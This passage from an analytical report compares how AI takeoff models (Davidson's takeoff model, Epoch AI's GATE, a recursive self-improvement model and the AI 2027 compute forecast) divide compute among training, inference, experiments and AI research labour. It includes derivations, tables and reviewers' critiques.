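| Share of global compute running AI software researchers | – | Rises quickly | About 20% of global compute |
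| Human labour in software research | Grows about 20% a year | Grows 25% a year | – |
| Human labour and equipment in hardware research | Grow about 4% a year | Grow about 17% a year | 1% of world GDP |

The "doubles or triples" reflects an inconsistency in Davidson's summary, which says the share grows about threefold a year but also gives the growth rate as 72%. His rates are continuous, so 72% only doubles the share each year. His estimate of takeoff time fits doubling, because growth in the share adds about 0.3 OOM a year in that estimate (own arithmetic). If he meant doubling, wake-up hardly changes how fast the share grows. Wake-up matters more for hardware research, where investment starts growing four times as fast.

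Faster economic growth also raises spending on the largest training run. If automation lifts GDP growth from 3% to 7%, that spending grows four percentage points faster. Davidson therefore assumes what fraction of income goes to training, and the simulation calculates the income.

### Dividing the remaining compute

Compute outside the largest run is available for AI workers in three sectors: goods and services, hardware research and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each sector a production function that combines capital, human labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. The simulation uses the three sectors' outputs to calculate the next period's capital and compute and how much work AI can automate. Human labour and general productivity grow independently of these outputs. In software research, physical compute for experiments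 takes the place of machines and buildings.

After wake-up, AI workers in software research get up to 20% of global compute. Hardware research gets a growing share, and goods and services get the remainder. Once the largest training run and software research both reach their ceilings, 70% of global compute is left for hardware research and the rest of the economy (own arithmetic).

Within a sector, people leave a task to AI when it becomes profitable to do so. *Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of Davidson's full study, uses email as an example. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can replace them only when there is enough compute to write more than a billion equally useful ones. A little above that level, it becomes profitable for all the human writers to move to tasks that AI can't yet do. Later tasks then take more compute to automate, because more people are doing each of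 them. Once AI has automated 90% of tasks, ten times as many people work on each remaining task as at the start (own arithmetic). The division of tasks between people and AI therefore depends on returns, but Davidson sets the training share and the division among sectors by assumption.

The production functions limit how much extra AI copies help, because plentiful work on one task only partly makes up for scarce work on another. In Davidson's simplified example, AI has automated half of all tasks and everyone has moved to the other half. If AI workers match people's output per task, total output doubles. Output rises to 4.6 times the original level with ten times as many AI workers, 6.6 times with a hundred times as many, and 8 times with an unlimited number (the 4.6 and 6.6 figures are this report's calculations). Limited equipment constrains output further. Davidson guesses that unlimited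 AI workers who could do every cognitive task, but had no extra capital, would raise GDP about sixfold and the speed of hardware research about a hundredfold.

### The default run from start to finish

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks in 2044, about five years after it can automate 20% of them. The simulation deploys AI workers as soon as a large enough training run exists.

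To estimate how many AI workers the world could run, suppose that the largest run uses its share of compute for a full year. Davidson assumes that an AI able to do any cognitive task needs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, or about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a year. The remaining compute can then run

$$\frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{T}{3.2 \times 10^{23}}$$

such workers, where $T$ is the effective compute in the largest run. The shares and worker numbers in the table are own arithmetic from Davidson's inputs and don't come from the simulation itself.

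| | Start | 20% automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | About 2039 | 2044 |
| Largest run, in effective FLOP | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $10^{32}$ | $10^{36}$ |
| Training share | 0.001–0.01% | 1–10% | 10% |
| Automated fraction | Under 1% | 20% | 100% |
| AI workers the other compute could run | 95,000–950,000 | 3–31 billion | 29 trillion |

The starting figure measures only the available compute, since no model in 2023 could do most human work. The count at 20% automation may be too low, because AI that handles only the easier tasks probably needs less compute per worker. Davidson's own estimate for full automation is about 10 trillion, which is close enough given how rough these inputs are.

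The share at 20% automation is uncertain because Davidson's figures imply two different values. His simple calculation of takeoff time allows the share to grow tenfold, which implies that it starts at 1%. But if the share kept nearly doubling each year after 2030, it would reach the 10% ceiling between about 2033 and 2037, before takeoff begins in the default run (own arithmetic). In that case, growth in the share would not speed up takeoff, and all the growth in training would have to come from better algorithms, better chips and more spending.

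Even 3 billion AI workers would be more than enough to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, so Davidson finds that a shortage of compute for running AI rarely delays automation. Training is the constraint most of the time, although the rule never gives the largest training run more than a tenth of the world's compute.

Davidson's model leaves out the time real organisations would take to put AI workers to use. A reviewer worried that growth can't keep accelerating towards a singularity unless the delay between inventing a better AI and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson agrees that the omission is a limitation. He expects delays to be short in AI research and chip production, which don't deal with the public, but he personally still forecasts a takeoff about 30% longer than in the simulations, partly because of such delays.

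### Using spare inference compute to replace training

With so much inference compute available, a smaller training run could be enough if each AI worker used more compute per task. Davidson suggests that giving a model 100 times as long to think might make up for a training run ten times too small. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times as large. In the simulation, this trade lowers the training compute needed to automate a task when there is enough inference compute to compensate. By his estimate, it could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and it brings full automation forward by about five years.

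How far extra inference can make up for a smaller training run depends on the exchange rate between them. In one of Davidson's examples, a training run of $10^{34}$ FLOP is 100 times too small, and compute that could run 100 billion AI workers yields the output of 1 billion fully capable ones. That is one OOM of inference for each OOM of training, while his other example takes two. With a 10% training share, the compute left over after a run of $10^{34}$ FLOP could run about 290 billion workers. They would do the work of 2.9 billion fully capable workers at the first rate, but only 29 million at the second (own arithmetic). Twenty-nine million is too few to replace the world's cognitive workers, but far more than the tens of thousands of people who, by Davidson's count, develop software for leading AI. This trade could therefore automate AI research well before it automated the whole economy.

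The reviewer saw a version with this trade switched off and rated that a serious flaw, because the results are so sensitive to the trade and developers would almost certainly make it. The reviewer also offered a theoretical model in which the trade works for no more than about 3 OOMs, which agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson's limit of two or three OOMs for combined techniques. Davidson seems to have accepted at least part of this criticism, since his published summary lists the trade among the reasons his dates are earlier than those of Bio Anchors, the Ajeya Cotra forecast that he extended. But the trade only changes how large a training run a task needs, and the share of compute for training still follows the same rule.

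### What a higher training ceiling does

In Davidson's simple calculation, which ignores AI's own contribution to progress, better software, better chips and higher spending add about 0.4 OOM a year to the largest training run. The rising training share adds another 0.3 OOM a year until it reaches the ceiling. The table extends the calculation to other ceilings and gap sizes, with the share starting at 1% (this report's arithmetic).

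| Ceiling on the training share | Takeoff with a 2-OOM gap | With a 4-OOM gap | With an 8-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 20.0 years |
| 3% | 3.8 | 8.8 | 18.8 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 15.8 |

A higher ceiling on the training share shortens takeoff only if the share has time to reach it. With a 2-OOM gap, takeoff ends when the share is about 7%, so raising the ceiling above 10% makes no difference. With a 4-OOM gap, raising the ceiling from 10% to 50% shortens takeoff by 21 months. In Davidson's simulations, AI automation makes crossing the gap about 2.5 times faster, which would shrink that reduction to roughly eight months.

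The starting share can matter more than the ceiling. If AI is easy to develop, takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a tiny fraction of the world's chips, and developers can cross a small gap mostly by using more of them. Davidson attributes most of the simulations in which takeoff lasts less than a year to this combination, together with AI having already automated a significant part of AI research when takeoff begins. If the share has already reached 10% before takeoff begins, a higher ceiling would mainly move the whole takeoff earlier, by up to about 21 months for a ceiling of 50% (own arithmetic).

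The ceiling isn't among the seven inputs that Davidson lists as most important for takeoff speed, which is some evidence that its exact value doesn't matter much. But the reviewer pointed out that this analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their defaults, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. In the table, for example, the effect of raising the ceiling depends on the size of the gap.

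### The case for a rule and the case against it

Past investment gives some idea of how quickly spending can rise, but nobody can observe what a larger training run will be worth halfway through a takeoff. Davidson based his growth rates on semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, the expansion of munitions production in wartime, and American defence and space research after the Second World War. These comparisons are loose, but they reflect the fact that factories and institutions take years to respond even when the reward is obvious, which an optimising planner can easily miss. To optimise the share, the planner would also have to know the size of the effective FLOP gap, and Davidson can't narrow its range to less than seven orders of magnitude.

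A rule is also easy to vary. Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, and the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with 10% under 0.8 years and 10% over 12.5. This spread may not be reliable. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the code repository, treats the conservative and aggressive values of each input as the 5th and 95th percentiles, but Davidson describes a sampling method that never goes beyond those values, which would make the spread too narrow. He also thinks he overstated the correlations between inputs, which would make it too wide.

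The main argument against the rule is that the training share can't respond to returns. Suppose that AI has automated 20% of tasks and the largest run is at its 10% ceiling. Doubling its share would leave 11% less compute for AI workers. In the simplified production function, this would lower output by less than 3%, even if AI workers had only just matched people on the automated tasks. It would also make the largest run 0.3 orders of magnitude larger, an increase that would otherwise take about nine months (own arithmetic). That looks like a very good trade, but the rule doesn't allow it. After full automation, the rule gives training too much compute. In the basic model, a larger run then has no tasks left to automate, but the rule still sets aside 10% of the world's compute for it.

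The reviewer's objection to the definition of effective compute may strengthen the case for a larger training share. Davidson multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm is worth the same factor in a small run as in a large one. Transformers seem to be an exception, because their advantage over older designs grows with scale. If the trend in the results the reviewer cites continued from $10^{24}$ to $10^{36}$ FLOP, Davidson's method would undervalue the improvement by a factor of about 150. That number is very speculative because it extrapolates over twelve orders of magnitude. But if the direction is right, concentrating compute in one large run is worth more than it is in the model, and the 10% ceiling gives up more progress than calculated above.

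In Davidson's model, investors wake up earlier if the hardest tasks become harder to automate, which makes no economic sense. This happens because the code puts the training compute needed for 5% automation below the level for 20% by a fixed fraction of the effective FLOP gap. If the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more training compute than Davidson thought, while the compute needed for 20% automation stays the same, the gap widens from 4 to 7 OOMs. The requirement for 5% automation then falls by a factor of about 12 (own arithmetic), which brings the wake-up date forward.

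Davidson acknowledges he doesn't model companies' incentives to invest, and calls his investment assumptions "hacky". In the simulation, the training share keeps rising to its ceiling whether or not the last training run paid for itself. If AI companies earned too little from their models to raise money for larger ones, training could stall well below 10% of global compute, and takeoff would be slower than in the simulation.

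## Letting a planner choose the training share

In *GATE*, a planner chooses the training share based on its returns, rather than following a rule as in Davidson's model. Each simulated year, the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. It also divides the world's effective compute between training AI and running AI workers. It makes these choices to maximize satisfaction from consumption over time, discounting the future by 5% a year.

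### How compute becomes workers

If $C(t)$ is the effective compute available at time $t$, the planner's compute budget is

$$D(t) + \int_0^1 C_{I,i}(t)\,di \le C(t).$$

$D(t)$ is the compute used for training, and it adds to $C_T$, the largest training run so far. $C_{I,i}$ is the compute that runs AI workers on task $i$. Tasks are numbered from 0, the easiest for AI, to 1, the hardest, and the integral adds up their compute. Epoch AI doesn't specify which real jobs are easy or hard for AI.

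Extra inference can make up for a training run that is too small:

$$C_{T+\iota} = C_T \times \iota^{1/m}.$$

Here $\iota$ is the factor by which inference compute rises, and $m$ is the exchange rate $c$ from the earlier sections. By default $m$ is 2 and $\iota$ can go up to 100,000, so a model can do tasks that would otherwise need a training run up to 316 times as large. The planner uses the extra inference only on tasks that need it.

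The result, $C_{T+\iota}$, determines the automated fraction, $f$. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and this stays the same until $C_{T+\iota}$ reaches a first threshold, $C_{\rm start}$. Between there and a second threshold, $C_{\rm full}$,

$$f = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\log(C_{T+\iota}/C_{\rm start})}{\log(C_{\rm full}/C_{\rm start})}.$$

AI can do every task once training compute exceeds $C_{\rm full}$, which is $10^{36.5}$ FLOP by default. The other defaults put $C_{\rm start}$ at about $10^{30.6}$ FLOP, so each factor of ten in training compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do (own arithmetic).

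The number of AI workers on a task, $N_i$, depends on $R_i$, the compute that one worker needs:

$$N_i = \frac{C_{I,i}}{R_i}, \qquad R_i = \max\left(1, \frac{C_i}{C_T}\right)^m \times r_i.$$

$C_i$ is the training compute needed to bring the compute per worker on task $i$ down to its minimum, $r_i$. If the largest training run uses at least $C_i$, the first factor is 1. If it uses less, each worker needs more than $r_i$. With $m = 2$, a task whose $C_i$ is 100 times the compute of the largest run takes 10,000 times the minimum compute per worker.

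By default, $r_i$ rises from $10^{15}$ FLOP a year for the easiest task to $10^{24}$ for the hardest. *GATE* bases the low end on early software that could read printed characters. For the high end, it takes an estimate of the human brain's computing power and raises it by one or two orders of magnitude.

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks the link between training compute and the compute needed to run a model needs a clearer justification. Inference prices per token are generally highest for the largest models, so a larger model can reduce the compute for a task only if it needs far fewer tokens. If ten times the training compute brings 3.2 times the compute per token, as estimated earlier, the number of tokens has to fall more than 300-fold for $m = 2$ and about 32-fold for $m = 1$ (own arithmetic). In the GPQA Diamond comparison, a tenfold difference in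 training compute went with a 14-fold difference in tokens. GATE takes its default of $m = 2$ from the top of the range of 1 to 2 that it cites from Villalobos and Atkinson. A value nearer 1 looks better supported and would favour less training.

### The cheapest plan for one task

An example with a single task shows what the running-cost formula does to the split. It is own arithmetic and comes from no source. Suppose $m = 1$, the task needs $10^{28}$ FLOP of training to run at its lowest cost, and the whole job would then take $10^{27}$ FLOP of inference. With a smaller training run, the total is

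$$C_T + 10^{27} \times \frac{10^{28}}{C_T}.$$

The two terms have a fixed product, so their total is smallest when they are equal, as in Erdil's example. The planner should train to $3.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP and use another $3.2 \times 10^{27}$ for running, for a total of $6.3 \times 10^{27}$. Full training would bring the total to $1.1 \times 10^{28}$, because the job is too small for the savings in running compute to offset the extra training compute.

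| Inference needed at the lowest running cost | Best training run | Inference used | Total | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{27}$ | 50% |
| $10^{27}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{27}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{27}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 50% |
| $10^{28}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{28}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{28}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{28}$ | 50% |
| $10^{29}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{28}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{29}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{29}$ | 9% |
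| $10^{30}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{28}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{30}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{30}$ | 1% |

With ten times the work, full training is the better choice. Up to that point the training share is a half, which matches the rule $c/(1+c)$ at $c = 1$. The rule applies because, while the training run is too small, output on the task is proportional to $C_{I,i} \times C_T^m$, which is the earlier formula $I \times T^c$ in GATE's notation. Once the run reaches $10^{28}$, more training saves nothing, and additional work requires only more inference.

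With $m = 2$, the plan that uses the least compute for the original job puts $5.8 \times 10^{27}$ into training and $2.9 \times 10^{27}$ into running, so training gets two thirds of the total. Full training becomes worthwhile at five times the original amount of work instead of ten.

### Before AI can do anything new

When the simulation starts in 2025, more training doesn't raise current output. It helps only with tasks that AI will do later. The largest training run is $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and even with the maximum amount of extra inference, it has to grow about 230-fold, to just over $10^{28}$ FLOP, before AI can do any new task (own calculation from the default values). AI already does the first 10% of tasks with the minimum inference compute, so a better model can't reduce the compute they need.

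The planner trains anyway because doing so reduces output very little. The starting supply of $10^{28}$ FLOP a year could run about 3 trillion AI workers on the easiest tenth of tasks, or more than 800 for every human worker, so another one would have almost nothing useful to do. Moving 90% of this compute into training would reduce output by only about 0.1% (own arithmetic).

The GATE paper charts how compute moves between uses, but its text gives no figures for the training share. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, read the share off a GATE graph as about 90% in 2024 and 2025, falling to 70% in 2028. They suggest that GATE's training category may include research experiments. In their own main forecast, 40% of AI compute in 2025 goes to training models that companies release, and the other 60% includes experiments, so the 40% isn't directly comparable with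 GATE's 90%.

The very high early training share depends heavily on GATE's assumption that the first tasks take very little compute. An AI worker running on the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example uses about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP a year, tens of thousands of times more than GATE's average for the first tenth of tasks. If those tasks took that much compute, the starting supply could run only about 70 million workers, and moving 90% of it to training would lower output by about 1.1% (own arithmetic). A patient planner might still accept that loss, but it is nine times as large as the loss under GATE's assumption. Today's inference is probably worth considerably more than GATE assumes, so the best training share today is probably lower than the graph suggests.

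### A wider range of tasks or more workers

Once training opens up new tasks, the planner has to choose between a wider range of tasks and more workers on the tasks that AI can already do. GATE combines all tasks into one total for labour:

$$\left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of human and AI workers on task $i$. The parameter $\rho$ is negative, so scarce tasks limit output as they do in Davidson's model. In GATE's own illustration, $\rho$ is −0.5, every task starts with the same amount of labour, and a third of the tasks then get unlimited labour. The total rises only 2.25 times, because the other two thirds hold it back.

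The table applies this to an economy in which AI can do half of all tasks. It uses the default $\rho$ of −0.65, keeps the capital stock fixed, spreads AI workers evenly over the tasks they can do, and lets people move to wherever they are most useful. Doubling the largest training run adds about 5 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

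| AI workers per human worker | Extra output from twice as many AI workers | Extra output from a largest run twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0% |
| 10 | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 17% |

When AI workers are scarce, spreading the same number over more tasks achieves nothing, so the planner should run more of them. When they are plentiful, the people doing the remaining tasks are the bottleneck, and a larger training run lets AI take over some of that work. The calculation slightly favours training because it ignores the extra compute each worker needs on harder tasks. But it also ignores an advantage of training: a larger run uses extra compute once, while extra workers use it every year.

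Training in this period also reduces the inference compute needed for some tasks AI can already do. When AI can first do half of all tasks, only about 12% of tasks run at the minimum compute per worker. The other 38% need more, up to 100,000 times the minimum. At $m = 2$, doubling the largest training run cuts the compute per worker on those tasks to a quarter. If the planner considered only a single year's work on those tasks, it would put two thirds of the compute into training, whereas tasks already at the minimum give it no such reason to train (own arithmetic). This reason for training weakens as more tasks reach the minimum.

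Faster growth also weakens the case for training, because it makes the planner want results sooner. The planner values each extra dollar less as households become richer, so it has less reason to sacrifice consumption now for people who will be much better off. With GATE's defaults, it discounts future consumption at 5% if consumption per person is constant, but at about 31% if it grows by 20% a year (own arithmetic).

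The balance also depends on what happens to people whose work AI takes over. In GATE's default setting, they move freely to the remaining tasks, but there is an alternative setting in which nobody can change tasks. With unlimited AI workers, doubling the largest training run then raises output by 10% instead of 17% (own arithmetic), because people displaced by AI can't help with the remaining tasks.

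Golub's main concern about this part of the model is that $\rho$ stays constant. An AI that handles routine work might make experienced staff more productive for a few years, then supervise or replace them. He thinks changes like this could alter many of GATE's qualitative results. The numbers in the table would also change, but the general pattern should hold as long as AI still can't do some of the necessary work.

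### When training stops paying

With the default numbers, AI can do every task once the largest training run reaches $10^{34}$ FLOP, though the hardest tasks need extra inference. The planner still has a reason to train, because larger runs keep reducing the compute needed for those tasks, up to $10^{36.5}$ FLOP. The benefit fades well before then, since only about 15% of tasks still need extra inference at $10^{35.5}$ FLOP.

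Suppose the planner wanted AI to do as much work in one year as the whole human labour force, 3.6 billion people spread evenly over all tasks. The plan that uses the least compute would train to about $1.1 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP, or 3.5% of the second threshold. Training and inference together would take about 5% of the compute needed for full training (own arithmetic). More work, or more years of work, would justify a larger training run.

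Beyond $10^{36.5}$ FLOP, more training has no value in GATE's equations, so the best training share is zero. No tasks are left to automate, and every AI worker already runs on the least compute possible. Chips lose about 30% of their capacity a year, but trained capability doesn't wear out, so no training is needed to maintain it.

In the formula $I \times T^c$, by contrast, training never loses its value. A planner who followed it at $c = 2$ after full automation in GATE would have only a third of the AI workers it could have, and would produce about half the output possible with the same capital. The loss is smaller in the one-task example. With $10^{29}$ FLOP of work, the optimal training run under the formula is $3.2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which should reduce inference to the same amount. In GATE, inference would stay at $10^{29}$ FLOP, and the total would be 20% higher than necessary.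 All these results are my own arithmetic.

GATE's minimum running cost is meant to account for all the savings from overtraining, so further training shouldn't make AI workers much cheaper. But the minimum also implies that AI never improves at a task beyond cheaply matching a person. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that the model makes "fatal" assumptions about takeoff that amount to ignoring superhuman performance, in speed or quality. If a larger model could design drugs that no number of human-level workers would find, training would still be worth paying for after full automation.

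The list of tasks is also fixed. Golub suggests that automation may create new work, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. If some new tasks needed a larger training run than any existing task, the planner would have to start training again. The zero share therefore reflects GATE's fixed ceiling more than how a real economy would behave. A smaller fall in the share seems more plausible, but Davidson's rule doesn't allow any fall.

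### Does extra inference make a difference?

Greenblatt also asked whether including inference compute changes GATE's results. It does change the date at which AI can first do a task. The maximum amount of extra inference replaces 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, which corresponds to about 38% of all tasks. By GATE's estimate, training compute is growing by about 5 orders of magnitude a decade, so the same progress from training alone would take about five years (own arithmetic).

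It has less effect on how much work AI does at first. The first new tasks need about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP a year for each worker, so the world's starting compute could run only about 13 million of them (own arithmetic), which is useful but small compared with 3.6 billion people. AI has a large effect on these tasks only after more training has reduced the compute needed to run it, or the supply of compute has grown.

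Extra inference may matter even more if very large training runs turn out to be impractical. *GATE* cites research suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between $10^{28}$ and $10^{31}$ FLOP. By default, GATE lets software become at most 10,000 times as efficient, so reaching the second threshold of $10^{36.5}$ effective FLOP would take at least $10^{32.5}$ physical FLOP, which is above that range. Reaching the $10^{34}$ effective FLOP needed to do every task with extra inference would take at least $10^{30}$ physical FLOP, which is within it (own arithmetic). If this limit is real, the planner should move compute to inference earlier than in GATE's simulations and accept that workers will need a lot of compute for the hardest tasks.

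GATE's use of a single multiplier for software also affects the training share. If most progress only reduced the compute needed to run existing work, there would be plenty of AI workers for a narrow range of tasks, and the planner would need to put more into training to widen that range.

### What the simulations show

GATE is too complicated to solve with a formula, so a computer starts with a guess at the planner's decisions for every year, including the split between training and inference, and keeps adjusting them to increase total satisfaction. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* reports early results in which investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time of the announcement. Most of this investment comes before AI produces much of value. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world in the model has enough effective compute to automate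 most tasks within two decades. During automation, its economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as the recent real-world average of around 3% a year.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, revisited these results three months later. Both had worked on GATE, and the speed of the change surprised them. In the default simulation, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. The simulation also shows the economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

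The amount of investment is even harder to believe. GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 is \$25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, whereas its estimate of actual spending on compute is \$200 billion a year. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about \$50 trillion a year, and that AI could capture much of this after full automation. Bringing that forward by even a few years could justify an enormous investment. But expanding so quickly is expensive. By GATE's formula for the cost of rapid expansion, \$25 trillion spent entirely on chips in the first year would add only about four times as much compute as \$200 billion (own arithmetic).

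Epoch AI built three optional settings to make the results less extreme. One reduces the return on research, because companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes the planner uncertain whether AI will ever automate everything. The third stops people from changing tasks. With all three on, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Reducing the return on research hardly changes investment in 2025. Adding a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks reduces investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than actual spending.

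A planner that doesn't know whether automation will stop at 30% can find out only by training a model large enough to go further (this follows from GATE's equations, though the paper doesn't discuss it). A large training run is therefore valuable partly for the information it provides. A cautious planner might invest less overall but still put a large share of its compute into training until it finds out.

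Potlogea and Ho don't claim to know why GATE's investment is so far above the real figure. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will be ready to do physical work. GATE may also be wrong in important ways that investors can see. They still take the results as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI could do. Golub similarly argues that companies ignore some of the risks they create as well as some of the benefits, so it isn't obvious that they do too little AI research.

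The gap seems a stronger reason to doubt GATE than to doubt investors, at least about dates and amounts. Greenblatt has the opposite complaint, that even the website's 95th-percentile scenario is much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely. Epoch AI says the simulations are conditional on their assumptions and aren't its forecasts. It recommends GATE for qualitative patterns and warns that the computer sometimes fails to find the best plan. If a result looks strange, whether for the training share or for growth, it is worth checking that it survives slight changes to the inputs.

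### One planner and many companies

GATE has one planner and one continuous training run for the entire world. Epoch AI admits this is "clearly false" but doesn't think it affects the results much, since a few large runs already account for most training compute. It could matter for the training share, though. If five companies divided the planner's training compute equally and each trained its own model, the world would spend just as much on training, but each run would be a fifth of the size, and the percentage of tasks AI could do would be about 11 points lower (own arithmetic).

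Competition could push the share in either direction from there. A company that repeats its rivals' training gets a model to sell, even if society gains little from having another one, so companies together may train more than the planner would. But each company needs revenue from inference long before full automation, while GATE's planner can wait. *GATE* lists the lack of competing companies among its main limitations, along with the assumption that training data will never run short. Golub suggests adding taxes and subsidies to the model, which would show how far a government could move companies towards the planner's choice. Greenblatt points out that GATE also has no separate category for the compute that researchers use in experiments.

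## Dividing compute when AI workers do AI research

In his review for Epoch AI, Greenblatt thinks the research experiments that *GATE* leaves out use more compute than either training or useful inference. The omission matters most for a laboratory that automates its own research. Such a laboratory can use its chips to serve customers, do final training runs, run AI researchers, or run the experiments those researchers need.

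An experiment often involves training a model too, usually a small one, to find out whether a new method works. The laboratory then discards the weights and keeps the result. If it devotes too little compute to experiments, its AI researchers will produce ideas faster than it can test them, but if it devotes too much, it will have few good ideas to test with that compute.

### Final training runs or research

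Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model research effort as a combination of human staff, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. In their model, research effort improves algorithms, and an AI system's capabilities depend on the effective compute in its final training run.

They roughly estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which implies that 1% more research effort raises efficiency by 1% in the long run. Effective compute in the final run is then proportional to training compute times research effort. If all research spending goes on compute, the best long-run split is half for final runs and half for research. If human salaries make up a third of research spending, final runs should get 60% of the compute (our calculation). A laboratory that wants results sooner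 should give final runs a larger share, because research takes time to improve efficiency.

The best split changes if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the final run, because a bigger final run then makes every experiment need more compute. Suppose that 1% more experiments and 1% more AI labour each raise research effort by 0.5%. If small experiments are good enough, the best split is 50% for final runs, 25% for experiments and 25% for AI labour. If experiments have to grow with the final run, each use gets a third (own arithmetic).

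### How better AI researchers change the split

As AI workers get better at research, each unit of inference compute provides more research labour. This is a reason to use more of the compute to run them, but it also means that fewer of them are needed to keep all the experiments going. Which effect is larger depends on how easily research labour can replace experiments.

The following derivation is own arithmetic and comes from no source. Let research output be

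$$R = \left[E^{\frac{s-1}{s}} + (e\,I_R)^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right]^{\frac{s}{s-1}},$$

where $E$ is experiment compute, $I_R$ is the compute that runs AI researchers, and $e$ is the research labour that one unit of $I_R$ provides. The elasticity of substitution, $s$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At $s = 0$ the laboratory needs them in fixed proportions. Above 1, it can make do with very little of either.

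One more unit of experiment compute adds research in proportion to $E^{-1/s}$. One more unit of researcher compute adds it in proportion to $e^{(s-1)/s} I_R^{-1/s}$. These have to be equal at the best split, so

$$\frac{I_R}{E} = e^{\,s-1}.$$

If one input matters more than the other, a constant multiplies the right-hand side, but raising labour per unit of compute by a factor of $e$ still multiplies the ratio by $e^{s-1}$.

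Suppose a laboratory splits its research compute evenly between AI researchers and experiments, and its AI researchers then become 100 times as productive. With $s = 0.5$, the ratio of AI researchers' compute to experiment compute falls to a tenth, so AI researchers get about 9% and experiments get 91%. With $s = 2$, the ratio rises 100-fold and AI researchers get 99%. With $s = 1$, the split stays even.

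The gain in research also depends on $s$. At $s = 0.5$, the laboratory gets 3.3 times as much research if it moves to the new split, but only twice as much if it keeps the old one. Even unlimited AI labour would raise research at most fourfold, because experiments would then use the whole budget and still limit progress. At $s = 2$, the same improvement raises research about 50-fold.

This calculation leaves out human researchers, who do most of the work at first. The table below assumes that AI researchers can replace people one for one and that, before any AI researchers are added, 1% more staff is as useful as 1% more experiment compute. The first column shows how large an AI workforce the laboratory could run if it used all its research compute to run it. The other columns show the best share of research compute for AI researchers (own arithmetic).

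| Possible AI workforce, as a multiple of human staff | $s = 0.5$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 42% | 83% |
| 100 | 8% | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

When $s$ is below 1, the share of compute for AI researchers rises at first and then falls, so a laboratory can't assume that a rising share will keep rising.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

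AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how the scenario's leading company would use its compute. The figures below are percentages of that compute, and two columns add up to 99 because of rounding.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
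| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 27 | 22 | 20 |
| Generating training data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Experiments | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Outside customers | 33 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Pretraining's share of total compute falls furthest, from 24% in 2024 to 1% at the end of 2027 (own arithmetic). In 2027 the company starts no large pretraining runs. It spends nearly all its training compute on further training of a 2026 model, including reinforcement learning, and uses more compute to generate data for that training. The share for customers falls because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them for research instead. Customers still get over 20 times as much compute as in 2024, because the company has 60 times as many chips by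 then.

Dean forecasts the large increase in experiments because automated labour makes experiment compute the main bottleneck. Running AI researchers takes no more than 6% of compute, because the company already has plenty of research labour and running more would take chips from experiments. That share is enough to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each at the start of 2027, and 600,000 copies at nearly twice that speed by the end of the year. The forecast's summary gives different figures, with 5–10% of compute for running AI researchers and about a million copies at the end of 2027.

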